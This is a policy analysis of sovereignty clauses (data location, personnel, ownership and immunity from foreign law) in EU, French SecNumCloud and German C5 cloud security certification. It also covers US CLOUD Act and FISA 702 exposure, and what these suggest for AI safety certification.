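# Sovereignty Clauses in Cloud Security Certification and What They Predict for AI Safety Certification

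## How security certification works and what a sovereignty clause adds

A security certificate is a formal statement, from a body recognised by a government or an industry, that a product or service meets a published set of security requirements. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet, often seek certificates because their customers cannot inspect the data centres themselves. Most of the requirements are technical, such as how the provider encrypts data, who holds administrator rights and how fast staff repair a known flaw. Since about 2020, several governments have wanted to add requirements, called sovereignty clauses, about where the provider keeps the data, who owns the company and which country's courts can give it orders. Governments face a similar choice in AI safety certification, in which a recognised assessor formally finds that an AI model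 or its developer meets stated safety requirements. They have to decide whether the nationality of the developer or the tester should count.

### From scheme to certificate

Every certificate is issued under a certification scheme, which consists of the requirements, the test methods and the rules for issuing certificates. Each scheme has an owner who can change it, and in the European Union that owner is in effect the European Commission. *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025) explains that, under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the Commission asks ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to draft a scheme and then adopts the draft as an implementing act. A committee of member-state representatives gives its opinion before adoption and can block it, so even a purely technical scheme is subject to a political vote.

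The scheme owner decides which products the scheme covers, what requirements they must meet, whether the maker may assess itself or needs an outside assessor, and how demanding the assessment is. The European Commission's *EU cybersecurity certification framework* lists three assurance levels: basic, substantial and high. Products with riskier intended uses should reach a higher level, which means stricter requirements or deeper checks.

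The provider then hires an assessor, which is a laboratory or audit firm accredited by a national body. That body examines the assessor's staff, methods and independence from the companies it assesses, usually against international standards (ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 for certification bodies), and can withdraw the accreditation. The assessor gathers evidence from policies, configuration files, access logs, interviews with engineers, and penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. All of this evidence is a sample; an auditor reads only some of the logs, from some of the systems, covering a period of months.

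A certification body uses that evidence to decide whether to issue the certificate. For the EU's high level, this body is normally a public authority or a private body acting with the authority's approval. The certificate names the service, the level and an expiry date, which is three years after issue in the draft European cloud scheme. Because a cloud provider may change its software every week, schemes commonly require surveillance, which consists of repeat audits, often yearly, and a duty to report serious flaws and major changes. If the service no longer meets the requirements, the certification body suspends or withdraws the certificate.

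European certification is voluntary unless EU or national law makes it compulsory. Member states may require "essential" and "important" organisations, such as power companies, hospitals and public administrations, to use certified products, and public buyers may take certificates into account in tenders. A single requirement in a voluntary scheme can therefore determine which providers sell cloud services to a ministry.

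### What one country can accept from another

A European certificate is valid in every EU member state, and European schemes replace national ones for the same products. The law firm Roschier's guide *Cybersecurity Act* gives the example of the first European scheme, which covers hardware and software products and replaced its national counterparts in February 2025. Across other borders there is no common legislator, so governments choose how much of each other's certification work to accept, an arrangement called mutual recognition.

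Suppose a Japanese laboratory tests a firewall. If Germany recognises test reports, a German certification body reads the Japanese report instead of repeating the tests, but still makes its own decision and issues its own certificate. Germany has to trust only the laboratory's competence, which accreditation is meant to establish. If Germany recognises certificates, it accepts the Japanese certificate as valid in Germany, and so also trusts the Japanese officials who judged whether the evidence was sufficient. The Common Criteria arrangement for IT products is based on recognising certificates.

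A government can go further and accept another country's rules as equivalent to its own, so that a company that follows the foreign rules needs no second check. The EU does this for personal data when the Commission finds that a country outside the EU protects such data adequately. The Commission made such a finding for the United States in July 2023, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht. EU judges had struck down an earlier arrangement because they thought Europeans had too little legal protection against American surveillance. A government that accepts equivalence has to trust the other country's legislature, courts and intelligence services, and a single court ruling can end the arrangement.

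### Four kinds of sovereignty clause

ENISA's May 2023 draft of the European cloud scheme contained clauses on location, personnel, ownership and immunity from foreign law, the four kinds that recur in these disputes. ENISA removed nearly all of them in a later draft, but Eckhardt and Hoffmann set out the wording in detail, so one can still ask what an assessor could have checked under each clause.

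At the draft's strictest level, the provider and its subcontractors had to store and process customer data only on system components in the EU, and staff had to run and monitor the service from there, with narrow exceptions for support. An assessor can check much of this by visiting the buildings, comparing the inventory of machines with the network, reading the settings that fix the storage region and looking for traffic that leaves it. These checks cannot show that no copy left between two audits. Knowing where a disk is also doesn't establish who can log in to it from another continent.

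**Personnel.** Only employees in the EU, or employees supervised by a screened EU resident, could have access to customer data. Auditors can check contracts, screening records and session logs, but they can't check loyalty or whether the person supervising a remote engineer understands the commands quickly enough to stop a harmful one. If a team abroad writes a software update and an EU resident installs it, the provider could satisfy the rule without becoming much less dependent on the team abroad.

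**Ownership and control.** The provider needed its registered office and global headquarters in the EU, and no company from a third country could hold effective control over it, directly or indirectly, alone or with others. ENISA took its definition of control from EU merger law. Checking for control is more a lawyer's work than an engineer's, because it means examining share registers, voting agreements and rights to appoint directors. Such a test can miss investors who coordinate without writing anything down. It can also miss dependence that doesn't involve shares, as when a European company runs its whole service on licensed American software and the licensor could stop the updates.

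The requirement of immunity from foreign law aims to ensure that no other country's law can compel the provider to hand over data or stop the service. Above the lower levels, the draft required a provider to include foreign law in its risk assessment and promise by contract to consider only investigation requests based on EU or member-state law. At the strictest level, the provider also needed technical and organisational measures to ensure that it did not comply with any other requests. An assessor can read the contract and test the measures, but these don't establish that the provider is immune, because that depends on what a foreign court would order.

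Clauses on all four subjects have a problem that technical requirements do not, because "foreign" means something different in each country. A sound Japanese test of a firewall's encryption is also informative in Germany. But a Japanese finding that a provider is free of foreign control means that it is free of control from outside Japan, and a German official would consider a Japanese-owned provider foreign-controlled. Two friendly countries could adopt the same clause word for word and still be unable to recognise each other's certificates, unless they agreed to count each other as home territory, as the EU draft did for the member states. They could still exchange technical test reports.

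### What American law reaches

The European argument about immunity is mainly about American law, especially two statutes. Criminal investigators use one, and intelligence agencies use the other.

The CLOUD Act of March 2018 grew out of a case in which Microsoft refused to hand over emails that it stored in Ireland. Congress settled the point in what is now section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which requires providers of electronic communication or remote computing services to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Investigators generally need a warrant from a judge to get the contents of communications. The FBI can demand some subscriber and billing records by administrative letter, without a judge's prior approval.

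Control of the data therefore decides whether the Act applies, wherever the data is stored. The Act doesn't define control, as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out, and American courts read the term broadly. Legal scholars at the University of Cologne reviewed the case law for the German interior ministry and concluded, in an opinion that became public in December 2025, that any executive who can have documents sent has control over them. A parent company will therefore usually control what its German subsidiary holds. A US court can order the parent to instruct the subsidiary, and can punish a refusal with fines or criminal measures. Keeping the data on a server in Frankfurt doesn't prevent this if someone within the court's jurisdiction can retrieve it.

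The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, as a witness at a French Senate hearing on 10 June 2025. Senators asked him whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French authorisation. He answered, "No, I cannot guarantee it," as PPC Land reported. His answer was an admission about the law and is not evidence that any such transfer had happened.

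European ownership does not fully remove the exposure either, because a provider could pass a strict ownership test and still fall under American jurisdiction. American courts decide jurisdiction case by case, based on a company's contacts with the United States. The Cologne scholars think that offering a cloud service to American customers can be enough if the proceedings concern that business. They cite *Plixer v. Scrutinizer*, in which a German IT company fell under US jurisdiction because of its English-language website and, according to datenrecht's summary, about 150 American customers and some $200,000 in revenue over several years. The case was a trademark dispute, not a demand for data, so it shows only how low the threshold for jurisdiction can be.

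A provider has limited ability to challenge a CLOUD Act order. The Act provides a specific ground for challenge only where disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with the United States, and datenrecht lists only the United Kingdom and Australia. In other cases, a provider can ask the court to respect foreign law, but the court has wide discretion. CMS's *EDPB rules on the CLOUD Act* explains that a foreign court's decision is not by itself a sufficient basis under EU data protection law for sending personal data abroad. A provider may therefore have to break either US or EU law.

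Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, is broader and less visible. It covers non-Americans whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write procedures, a special court that sits in secret approves them for up to a year, and the government then directs providers to help. No judge approves the individual targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports an estimated 349,823 of them in 2025. In 2022 a data-centre operator persuaded the court that the law did not cover companies of its kind. Congress responded in 2024 by extending the law to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. For servers abroad, the Cologne scholars again treat an American company's control as decisive.

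This law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but directives already in force continue until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), and Congress was still debating renewal in late November. Without a renewal, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. An assessor who signed a three-year finding of immunity in 2025 would have vouched for a legal position that may change twice before the certificate expires.

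Encryption offers partial protection. If only the customer holds the keys, the provider has nothing readable to hand over, and the Cologne scholars think the duty to disclose would then probably not apply. But they warn that American procedure obliges parties to preserve evidence, and that a provider that deliberately locks itself out of its own systems risks penalties. Customer-held keys suit storage, but a server that has to search or calculate with the data normally needs it in readable form. Encryption also doesn't remove records of who connected and when.

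### Security risk or market barrier

Supporters of sovereignty clauses argue that access ordered by a foreign government is a security problem. Every European scheme has to protect data against "unauthorised" access and disclosure, and to a French ministry, an American order with no standing in French law is unauthorised access. The provider would carry out the order using its own legitimate administrator rights, which would not trigger an intrusion alarm. An audit showing that the provider has full control of its systems therefore gives little assurance, because the provider itself is under orders. The concern extends beyond American law. The French senator Olivia Richard also lists Chinese and Indian laws that oblige companies to give data to the state, in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025). Few buyers can assess foreign surveillance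 law themselves, and certificates exist to give buyers information they cannot get on their own.

Opponents reply that a provider's exposure to foreign law is not a property of its service. If a Canadian company bought a Dutch cloud provider, the service would lose its certificate under a control test even if its code, locks and staff stayed the same. Opponents also doubt that American law is exceptional. The U.S. Department of Justice maintains that the CLOUD Act restated a long-standing principle and gave investigators no new authority, and that the Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires every member state to have the same power over providers in its territory. This argument is fair for the CLOUD Act but weaker for section 702, which is not a tool for ordinary criminal cases. It also does not address Europeans' main worry, that they can vote and sue over their own governments' powers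 but have far less recourse against a foreign government's. Some German lawyers take a middle position, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*. They argue that an abstract risk from foreign law does not make a provider unreliable as long as nobody has proved systematic breaches of European law.

A strict control test shuts out most of the present cloud supply in Europe, where three American companies hold 63 per cent of the market, according to Richard's report. Richard warned that requiring immunity for all public cloud contracts could amount to discrimination by nationality, which trade and procurement rules allow only for compelling reasons. Services with SecNumCloud, the French qualification that includes protection from foreign law, cost 25 to 40 per cent more than the same provider's other services. That surcharge also covers technical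 requirements, so the sovereignty clauses alone must cost less, but nobody has calculated how much. France's competition authority also warned that the cost of qualifying could keep out the young European companies that such rules might otherwise help.

Supporters of sovereignty clauses have the stronger argument about the risk, at least for data that a foreign state would want. But that risk is hard to address through a certificate, because an assessor can confirm a provider's address or shareholder list but can only give an opinion on its immunity from foreign law. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency that awards SecNumCloud, accepts that foreign powers' interest in public data varies widely, so Richard's committee limited the proposed obligation to sensitive data. ENISA's more modest first cloud draft, from December 2020, let providers choose their location and governing law but required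 them to disclose both. An assessor can check these disclosures, and a customer can weigh them against the sensitivity of its own data.

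## France's SecNumCloud: limits on foreign ownership in a national scheme

France added sovereignty clauses to SecNumCloud, a working certification scheme, in March 2022, so there are now more than four years of results to judge them by. ANSSI, which runs the scheme, published a draft for comment in 2014 and the first applicable version in December 2016. It calls its certificate a qualification and awards it to individual services, so one company can sell both qualified and unqualified services.

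Most of the scheme is ordinary security work. ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), the text of version 3.2, requires an audit by an approved firm before the assessment and at least one every year after it. The auditors sample the configuration of servers and network equipment, try to break in through the administration interfaces, and read the source code of security functions the provider wrote itself. A major change to the service also requires a review. In *Comments to ANSSI on SecNumCloud* (2021), BSA, a trade association of software companies, welcomed the scheme's reliance on international standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, because assessors can then use criteria the industry already agrees on.

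### What version 3.2 added

The main purpose of version 3.2 was to add protection from non-EU law. Most of the new rules are in requirement 19.6. The first requires the provider's registered office, central administration and principal establishment to all be in an EU member state. A French subsidiary of an American company could meet that rule, but it would fail the next one, on shareholding.

Companies based outside the EU may not hold more than 24 per cent of the provider's capital or voting rights individually, or more than 39 per cent together. If an American fund and a Japanese telecoms group each owned 20 per cent of a French cloud company, and its French founders owned the rest, each foreign holder would be below 24 per cent, but their combined 40 per cent would disqualify the company. If the fund then sold one percentage point to an EU buyer, the foreign total would fall to 39 per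 cent and the company would meet both limits.

The same limits apply to votes as to capital, and a holder's share of each can differ. If the two foreign holders each had 19 per cent of the capital, their holdings would be within both limits. But if their shares carried double votes and nobody else's did, they would have 76 of the 138 votes for every 100 shares, or 55 per cent.

The limits also cover indirect holdings, but requirement 19.6 contains no formula for calculating them. Suppose an American company owns 60 per cent of a French holding company, which owns 30 per cent of the provider. Multiplying the stakes gives the American company 18 per cent, which is allowed. But if the whole 30 per cent is counted as American because the American company controls the holding company, the provider fails the requirement.

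For companies listed on a regulated market, only foreign holders who have declared their stake under the French commercial code count toward the limits, and the lowest threshold for declaring is 5 per cent. On a plain reading, ten unconnected American funds with 4.9 per cent each could own 49 per cent of a listed provider without breaking either limit. The rule is aimed at shareholders who could direct the company, which scattered investors usually can't do.

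The foreign shareholders cannot hold a veto under a contract or the company's statutes, or the right to appoint most members of its governing bodies, whatever the size of their stakes. The provider must tell customers within one month about any legal, organisational or technical change that could affect its compliance with these rules. A customer can leave without penalty if the service loses its qualification.

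The location rules appear to be older, since ANSSI does not list them among the chapters it changed in 2022. The provider must store and process customer data in the EU, along with technical data such as administrators' identities, system logs and access settings. Staff must also administer and supervise the service from the EU. Customer support can come from elsewhere if the provider lists the permitted operations and controls the access from inside the EU. The data centres can be in any member state. The only specifically French rule is that the customer interface and first-level support must be available in French.

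The ownership limits have changed the assessors' job. LSTI, a firm that carries out the assessments, says in *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* that the 2022 version has a major legal component covering company formation and shareholding. Assessors work from a grid that lists each requirement and the minimum checks for it.

### Who has to use it

At first the obligation rested on government instructions. In a July 2021 circular, the prime minister told state bodies to put sensitive data only on qualified commercial clouds. Parliament made this law in May 2024 through Article 31 of the SREN law on digital regulation, but the article could not take full effect without a decree, which took another 23 months.

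Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services* (2026) summarises the resulting rules, in force since 17 April 2026. The duty covers state administrations, state operators (public bodies that carry out tasks for the state) and six public interest groups, including the digital health agency, the centre that gives researchers secure access to data, and the national registration system for social housing. It applies when these bodies put particularly sensitive data with a private cloud provider. In August 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu signed an order that made version 3.2 itself compulsory for such data, according to Boero's *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (2026).

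The government evidently expected gaps in supply, since the decree allows generous exemptions for projects that were already running on other clouds. If no compliant French service exists, the body can get a one-year exemption and renew it. Once a compliant service exists, the exemption can last up to 18 months.

The duty does not yet cover town halls and regional councils. The Senate has rewritten a bill that would extend Article 31 to local authorities, according to a summary from the Assemblée nationale. The bill came out of the Senate inquiry that heard Microsoft France's Anton Carniaux in June 2025. He admitted that he could not rule out American access to French data in services that Microsoft runs itself. This helps explain why a promise to keep data in French data centres did not satisfy French officials.

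The supply of qualified services is growing. TelcoTitans' *Chief Trust Officer on Orange Business' 'gold' standard for secure cloud services* counted nine qualified providers in mid-2025. S3NS joined them in December 2025 and Numspot in September 2026, when OVHcloud, already a qualified provider, also had its public cloud qualified (LeMagIT, *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification*, 2026). Orange Business obtained a second qualification in October (ABC Bourse, *Orange Business obtient une seconde qualification SecNumCloud*, 2026), and Free Pro announced its first on 1 December. That makes about a dozen providers if the original nine have all kept their status. Some providers have more than one qualified service, so the number of services is higher.

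### American technology under French operators

The shareholding limits keep Google and Microsoft from owning a qualified provider, but a provider can still use their software under requirement 19.6, which sets separate rules for suppliers. A supplier from outside the EU, or controlled by a company outside it, must have no technical means of obtaining the customers' data or technical data about them. Unless the supplier is itself qualified, it must also guarantee the provider "operating autonomy", which ANSSI defines as the ability to keep the service going with the provider's own skills or with services available from at least two outside companies.

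Two ventures use this route. S3NS, whose legal name is Thales Cloud Sécurisé, belongs to the French defence and electronics group Thales and runs a version of Google Cloud. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) qualified S3NS's infrastructure, platform and container services on 17 December 2025, for three years. ANSSI also attests there that the service offers "protection" from non-EU law. Lecornu used a stronger word, "immunity", when he defined digital sovereignty in a February 2026 circular on public purchasing, summarised by Mondaq.

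Bleu offers Microsoft's Azure cloud and Microsoft 365 office software. Capgemini and Orange created the company in January 2024 and each own half of it, according to Orange Business. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* gave the first half of 2026 as Bleu's expected qualification date. *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported that Bleu opened several dozen services to general customers in October 2026 and planned to have about a hundred by the end of the year. A company can launch services commercially before ANSSI qualifies them, so the launch does not establish a qualification date.

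The CLOUD Act applies only to data that a company controls, so if Thales employees run the machines and Google cannot log in, an American order to Google should yield no customer data. That is a much better position than Microsoft France's. But the protection depends on the technical separation being real, and no American court is known to have ruled on a venture of this kind.

The weak point is that Google still writes the software. An update could in principle contain a hidden way to send data out, placed there under a secret order or by an attacker who had broken into Google. S3NS has an unusual defence against this. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, it has access to Google's source code and uses it to audit the software and hardware. SecNumCloud 3.2 also has rules on remote maintenance and on monitoring outbound traffic, which could expose a leak that the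 code review missed. Still, no team can read every line of a system that large, and the three-year qualification will cover many updates written after ANSSI granted it.

Google or Microsoft could also stop sending updates, by choice or because the US government banned their export. The data would stay in France and the servers would keep running. S3NS could probably fix some faults using the source code, but newly discovered security flaws would accumulate and new features would stop. The operating-autonomy rule addresses the first months of such a cutoff much better than the years that follow. Owning the joint venture would not help, because the American company holds the rights to the software.

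In the foreword to ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), the agency's director, Vincent Strubel, names a technological cut-off and the reach of foreign law as distinct risks. Abilian, a French open-source software company with a commercial interest in the matter, made the same distinction when it assessed Bleu, before Bleu had qualified. It gave Bleu full marks for operating under EU law and 125 points out of 167 on exposure to foreign law, and did not credit it with full autonomy.

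### Disclosure instead of exclusion in Germany

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, takes a different approach in its cloud catalogue C5, first published in 2016. An independent auditor checks a provider against the catalogue's security criteria and writes a report for the provider's customers. The provider must disclose where it processes data, which jurisdiction it is subject to and how it handles requests from government agencies, but none of these answers disqualifies it. An American company can obtain a C5 report if its description is accurate and its security is good enough, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have one.

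An auditor can check the answers, as with the disclosures in ENISA's first cloud draft, but the buyer has to work out what they mean. C5 makes the exposure visible but does not reduce it, and a buyer who already depends on one American provider may read the answers and renew the contract anyway.

Besides excluding some providers, SecNumCloud requires providers to give customers, on request, the information they need to judge the risk from non-EU law. A provider that had passed the French scheme would therefore already have prepared much of what a German customer wants to know.

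That overlap has not led to mutual recognition. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government said that C5 rests on a different and independent evaluation system and had not been recognised as equivalent to SecNumCloud. It added that remarks by the BSI's president did not commit France or the EU. France and Germany share a single market and count the same 27 states as home territory, so neither needs to treat the other's companies as foreign. They still do not accept each other's results, because a C5 report does not resolve the questions about ownership and foreign access that matter most to France.

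### What each scheme bought

The French rules changed how American companies sell to the French state. Orange presented Bleu from its commercial launch as a "cloud de confiance", or trusted cloud, a status that requires SecNumCloud 3.2. Google agreed to let another company run its cloud and inspect its code, which American providers rarely do. American providers probably would not have accepted such terms if a French data centre and a good audit report had been enough. French providers also gained a protected market for the state's most sensitive data.

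SecNumCloud qualification has been slow and expensive. *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* (Boero, 2026) reports that Free Pro needed more than two years to qualify one private cloud service. Customers pay the 25 to 40 per cent surcharge that Richard reported. Bleu's catalogue is also still incomplete, nearly three years after the company was created.

Not every clause adds enough protection to justify its burden. The supplier rule provides most of the protection against the CLOUD Act, because it deals directly with who can obtain the data. The shareholding limits are less precise. A Japanese investor with 25 per cent and no special rights could hardly force a French provider to hand over files, yet its stake disqualifies the provider. Google, by contrast, can write the provider's entire platform without disqualifying it. However, an assessor can check the limits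 from a share register, and they keep every foreign shareholder well short of control. A rule based only on actual control would fit the risk better but cause more disputes.

With C5, Germany got much wider coverage at a lower cost, including the services its companies already used. It did not get a domestic operator for American software or any protection from American orders. That seems a reasonable trade-off for ordinary business data. For police files or health records, the French approach offers more, provided the buyer also plans for software updates stopping.

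The only foreign certificates that the 2026 decree accepts in place of SecNumCloud are equivalent ones from the EU or the European Economic Area, and the service must also be protected against unauthorised access by the authorities of third countries. C5 does not require such protection. A European certificate could have met the condition if it had included the French rules, as France had been seeking in Brussels.

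## The dispute over the European cloud certification scheme, 2019 to 2025

The European scheme that France hoped to shape began without any sovereignty clauses. The Cybersecurity Act took effect in June 2019, and on 9 December that year the Commission asked ENISA to draft a certification scheme for cloud services, known as EUCS. The Commission wanted a single certificate to replace the various national ones, and hoped it would encourage European companies to use the cloud. ENISA had produced 26 numbered versions by May 2023, but the Commission had not adopted any version by the end of 2025.

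### A first draft that asked only for disclosure

In March 2020, ENISA set up a working group of twenty members from cloud providers, customers and audit firms, plus about a dozen participants from accreditation bodies and member states. ENISA published the first public draft, *EUCS* (2020), on 22 December 2020. The draft used the Act's three assurance levels. ENISA described the scheme as a technical tool to help customers choose, and wrote that it "does not enforce any restrictions on geographical location of data or processing". The draft required providers to publish where they stored and processed data and which law applied. At the high assurance level, they also had to document where their support staff worked.

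No provider would have failed because of its nationality. Amazon could have obtained a high certificate for a service run partly from Seattle if the service was secure enough and Amazon disclosed the location. This was close to the German approach, and ENISA had drawn heavily on C5 for its security requirements and more lightly on SecNumCloud. Much of the later dispute was about whether to move the scheme from the German model to the French one.

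### How the clauses came in

During 2021 France, Germany, Italy and Spain circulated a non-paper, an informal paper used to test support among governments, on immunity from non-EU law. The Dutch government replied that this was a question for Europe's politicians. The Commission nevertheless took up the idea and, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's commentary *EU digital sovereignty requirements*, asked ENISA in April 2022 to add sovereignty requirements. *Building Resilience?*, a brief from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, also traces the clauses to a Commission request. ENISA's own version history is consistent with this. It lists a version for the Commission's review in April 2022 and changes to the levels after the Commission's review that September.

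The protests started about a year before the draft of May 2023, which Eckhardt and Hoffmann treat as the first with specific sovereignty clauses. In June 2022 AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, and several European digital business groups objected in the *Joint industry statement on the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services* (2022). The versions circulating at the time applied the strictest rules, including data localisation, to the whole of the high level, as Simon, Stephenson and Zivkovic explain in *Latest Draft of the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services* (2023). A provider that wanted the top certificate for technical reasons, perhaps because its customers were banks, would have had to meet the sovereignty rules too.

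ENISA narrowed this in May 2023. In ENISA's *EUCS* (2023) it divided the high level in two, calling the halves CS-EL3 and CS-EL4, and put the sovereignty clauses into a separate annex. A draft that Politico leaked that August used the name "high+" for the top level, and the name stuck. The May annex required the following:

| Subject | CS-EL1 (basic) and CS-EL2 (substantial) | CS-EL3 (high) | CS-EL4 (high, later "high+") |
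|---|---|---|---|
| Customer contracts | Law and courts of an EU member state | Same | Same |
| Foreign orders for data | Nothing | A contractual promise to consider only requests under EU or member-state law | The same promise, plus technical and organisational measures to enforce it |
| Location | Nothing | At least one option with all storage and processing in the EU | Everything in the EU, with narrow exceptions |
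| Staff access to customer data | Nothing | Staff in the EU, or supervised by a screened employee there | Same |
| Headquarters and control | Nothing | Nothing | EU headquarters and no control from outside the EU |

ENISA defined the lower levels partly by the attacker a service should withstand. At CS-EL1 this was one person repeating a known attack, at CS-EL2 a small team using known techniques, and at CS-EL3 a highly skilled team that could find or buy unknown flaws. CS-EL4 kept the same attacker as CS-EL3 and added only the stricter sovereignty rules, so it was not a harder technical test. Opponents who called the top level political could point to this, though more penetration testing would not protect a service against an order from a foreign court.

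ENISA meant CS-EL4 for data whose exposure would probably endanger people's lives or health, disturb public order or safety, or compromise intellectual property. Including intellectual property made the level much broader, because ENISA's examples included production methods and industrial strategies. A car maker's design files might have belonged there along with police records.

### Who would have failed in 2023

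The control clause barred companies based outside the EU from having "positive or negative effective control" of the provider, even through other companies or jointly with partners. Negative control means the power to block decisions. ENISA used the test from merger law, under which someone has control if their rights or contracts give them the possibility of decisive influence, rather than the shareholding limits in France's SecNumCloud. A Japanese investor with 25 per cent and no special rights would therefore probably have been acceptable, unlike in France, but an American fund with 10 per cent and a veto over the annual budget probably would not.

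Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have failed CS-EL4 for any service they ran themselves, because their headquarters are in the United States. Simon and colleagues expected that even separate European offerings, such as the recently announced AWS European Sovereign Cloud, would only partly meet the requirements. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, one 2023 draft required American companies to set up a joint venture with a European company. The May annex does not require this, but the obvious remaining option was to license the technology to a European-controlled operator, as Google does with S3NS.

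Some European companies would also have had difficulties. Under ENISA's rules, a software company that ran on another provider's cloud could reuse that provider's certificate only if the certificate was at the same level or higher. A Danish company that had built its product on Amazon's servers could not have reused Amazon's certificate at CS-EL4.

American providers could in principle have reached CS-EL3, but they would have had to sign the promise about foreign orders. A provider subject to the CLOUD Act might then have had to break either its contract or American law. ENISA intended foreign investigators to go through a member state, for example by requesting legal assistance.

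The draft was also unclear about who would judge ownership. In the introduction to the annex, ENISA wrote that certification bodies typically lack the legal and financial skills to assess control. It therefore wanted a government authority to do so, and the certification body to check only that the authority had made a positive finding. A few pages later, it assigned this task to the bodies that issue high-level certificates, under the responsibility of the national certification authority. A company with a complicated shareholding might have received different answers in France and Ireland. ENISA planned to have the national bodies review each other's work, which would have reduced that risk.

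### Who stood where

France, Italy and Spain pressed for the clauses. France had the most to gain, since it already had such rules at home and a European version would have given its qualified providers an advantage in 26 more countries. Supporters also had an argument that did not depend on French interests: if each government wrote its own clause, a provider could face many definitions of a trustworthy company. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Changes to the EU Cloud Services Cybersecurity Certification Scheme* made this argument on behalf of small technology companies and added that weaker rules would prolong Europe's dependence on foreign providers.

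Ireland, Sweden and the Netherlands replied that a requirement to be based in Europe reflected political concerns and did not belong in a cybersecurity scheme, according to Inside Privacy's *Implications of the EU Cybersecurity Scheme for Cloud Services*, a law-firm blog post. They wanted ministers to discuss the requirement. By 2 December 2022, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia had joined them as co-signatories of the Council of the EU's *Perspective on cloud certification and data sovereignty under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022). Four days later, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Poland raised the matter at a meeting of telecoms ministers, according to Cloud Communications' *Concerns escalate at highest political leval on EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme*.

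The opposing governments feared heavy costs for the cloud sector and its customers, and doubted that the clauses complied with trade law. They also predicted a "race to the top", in which buyers would ask for the high level without needing it. Commercial interests influenced this side too. Ireland, for example, hosts the European headquarters of Google and Microsoft.

Germany backed the 2021 non-paper on immunity with France but later took a middle position. By early 2023 it was working with France, Spain and the opposing states on a joint document about alternatives. AFME, a banking and capital markets association, responded to that document in *European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS)* (2023). German companies had interests on both sides, since many relied on American clouds while others sold competing services.

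Businesses split roughly between those that bought cloud services from American companies and those that competed with them. Thirteen associations of cloud providers and users complained in December 2022 that the scheme would reduce choice of technology, according to Agence Europe's *Industry concerned about ENISA’s proposed cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services* (2022). European banks, clearing houses, insurers and some start-ups wanted certification to be based on technical criteria. Most of the European cloud and telecoms companies that spoke up wanted to keep the clauses.

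Ordinary customers' preferences are harder to determine. In a 2024 German survey that Eckhardt and Hoffmann cite, just under 60 per cent of respondents placed great importance on factors such as a data centre in Germany or the EU, or a trustworthy country of origin. About 53 per cent would not consider a data centre in the United States. But 97 per cent cared about performance, and respondents did not have to choose between performance and sovereignty.

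### What the clauses might have cost

The opponents complained that nobody had carried out an economic impact assessment. This was fair, but an assessment would have been difficult because the cost depended mainly on how many customers would have to buy services certified at the top level. No draft settled that, because national governments, the Commission and individual buyers would make the decision.

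Eckhardt and Hoffmann put the European cloud market at about €87 billion in 2022, and French customers pay 25 to 40 per cent more for SecNumCloud services. If a tenth of the market had moved to CS-EL4 at the same surcharge, customers would have paid roughly €2.2 billion to €3.5 billion more a year. If half had moved, they would have paid €11 billion to €17 billion more. The French surcharge also pays for technical requirements, which makes these figures too high, but they leave out the cost of switching provider and of losing features that only the American clouds offer.

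Critics also expected the clauses to harm security. Eckhardt and Hoffmann collect their arguments: more data centres to defend, too few qualified staff to run them, less sharing of information about attacks across borders, and dependence on the few providers that complied. The last concern was realistic in 2023, when Europe had few qualified alternatives. The other arguments apply much more to a rule covering the whole high level than to one covering a small class of state secrets. ENISA defined sensitive data so broadly that it was unclear which kind of rule CS-EL4 would be.

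### The March 2024 draft

Belgium, which chaired the meetings of EU ministers in the first half of 2024, proposed a compromise. Under its plan, which Nordot reported, the certificate would cover only functional security requirements. Providers seeking the highest level would declare the facts relevant to sovereignty, including which countries' jurisdiction they were subject to, in a separate document, the International Company Profile Attestation (ICPA). Customers would receive this information. Member states could put their own sovereignty requirements into contracts without affecting the certificate, as the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Score* explains. An American provider could therefore hold the top certificate in every member state and still lose a contract with a French ministry.

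ENISA's next draft, dated 22 March 2024, removed the sovereignty annex and merged CS-EL3 and CS-EL4 back into a single high level. It kept one clause in full, which required customer contracts at all three levels to be governed by the law of a member state and disputes to be settled only by courts or arbitrators in the EU. Providers still had to disclose their jurisdiction and where they processed, stored and backed up data. American companies could meet all these requirements without changing their ownership. ENISA named the financial sector, which had objected to the earlier clauses, as a suitable user of the new high level.

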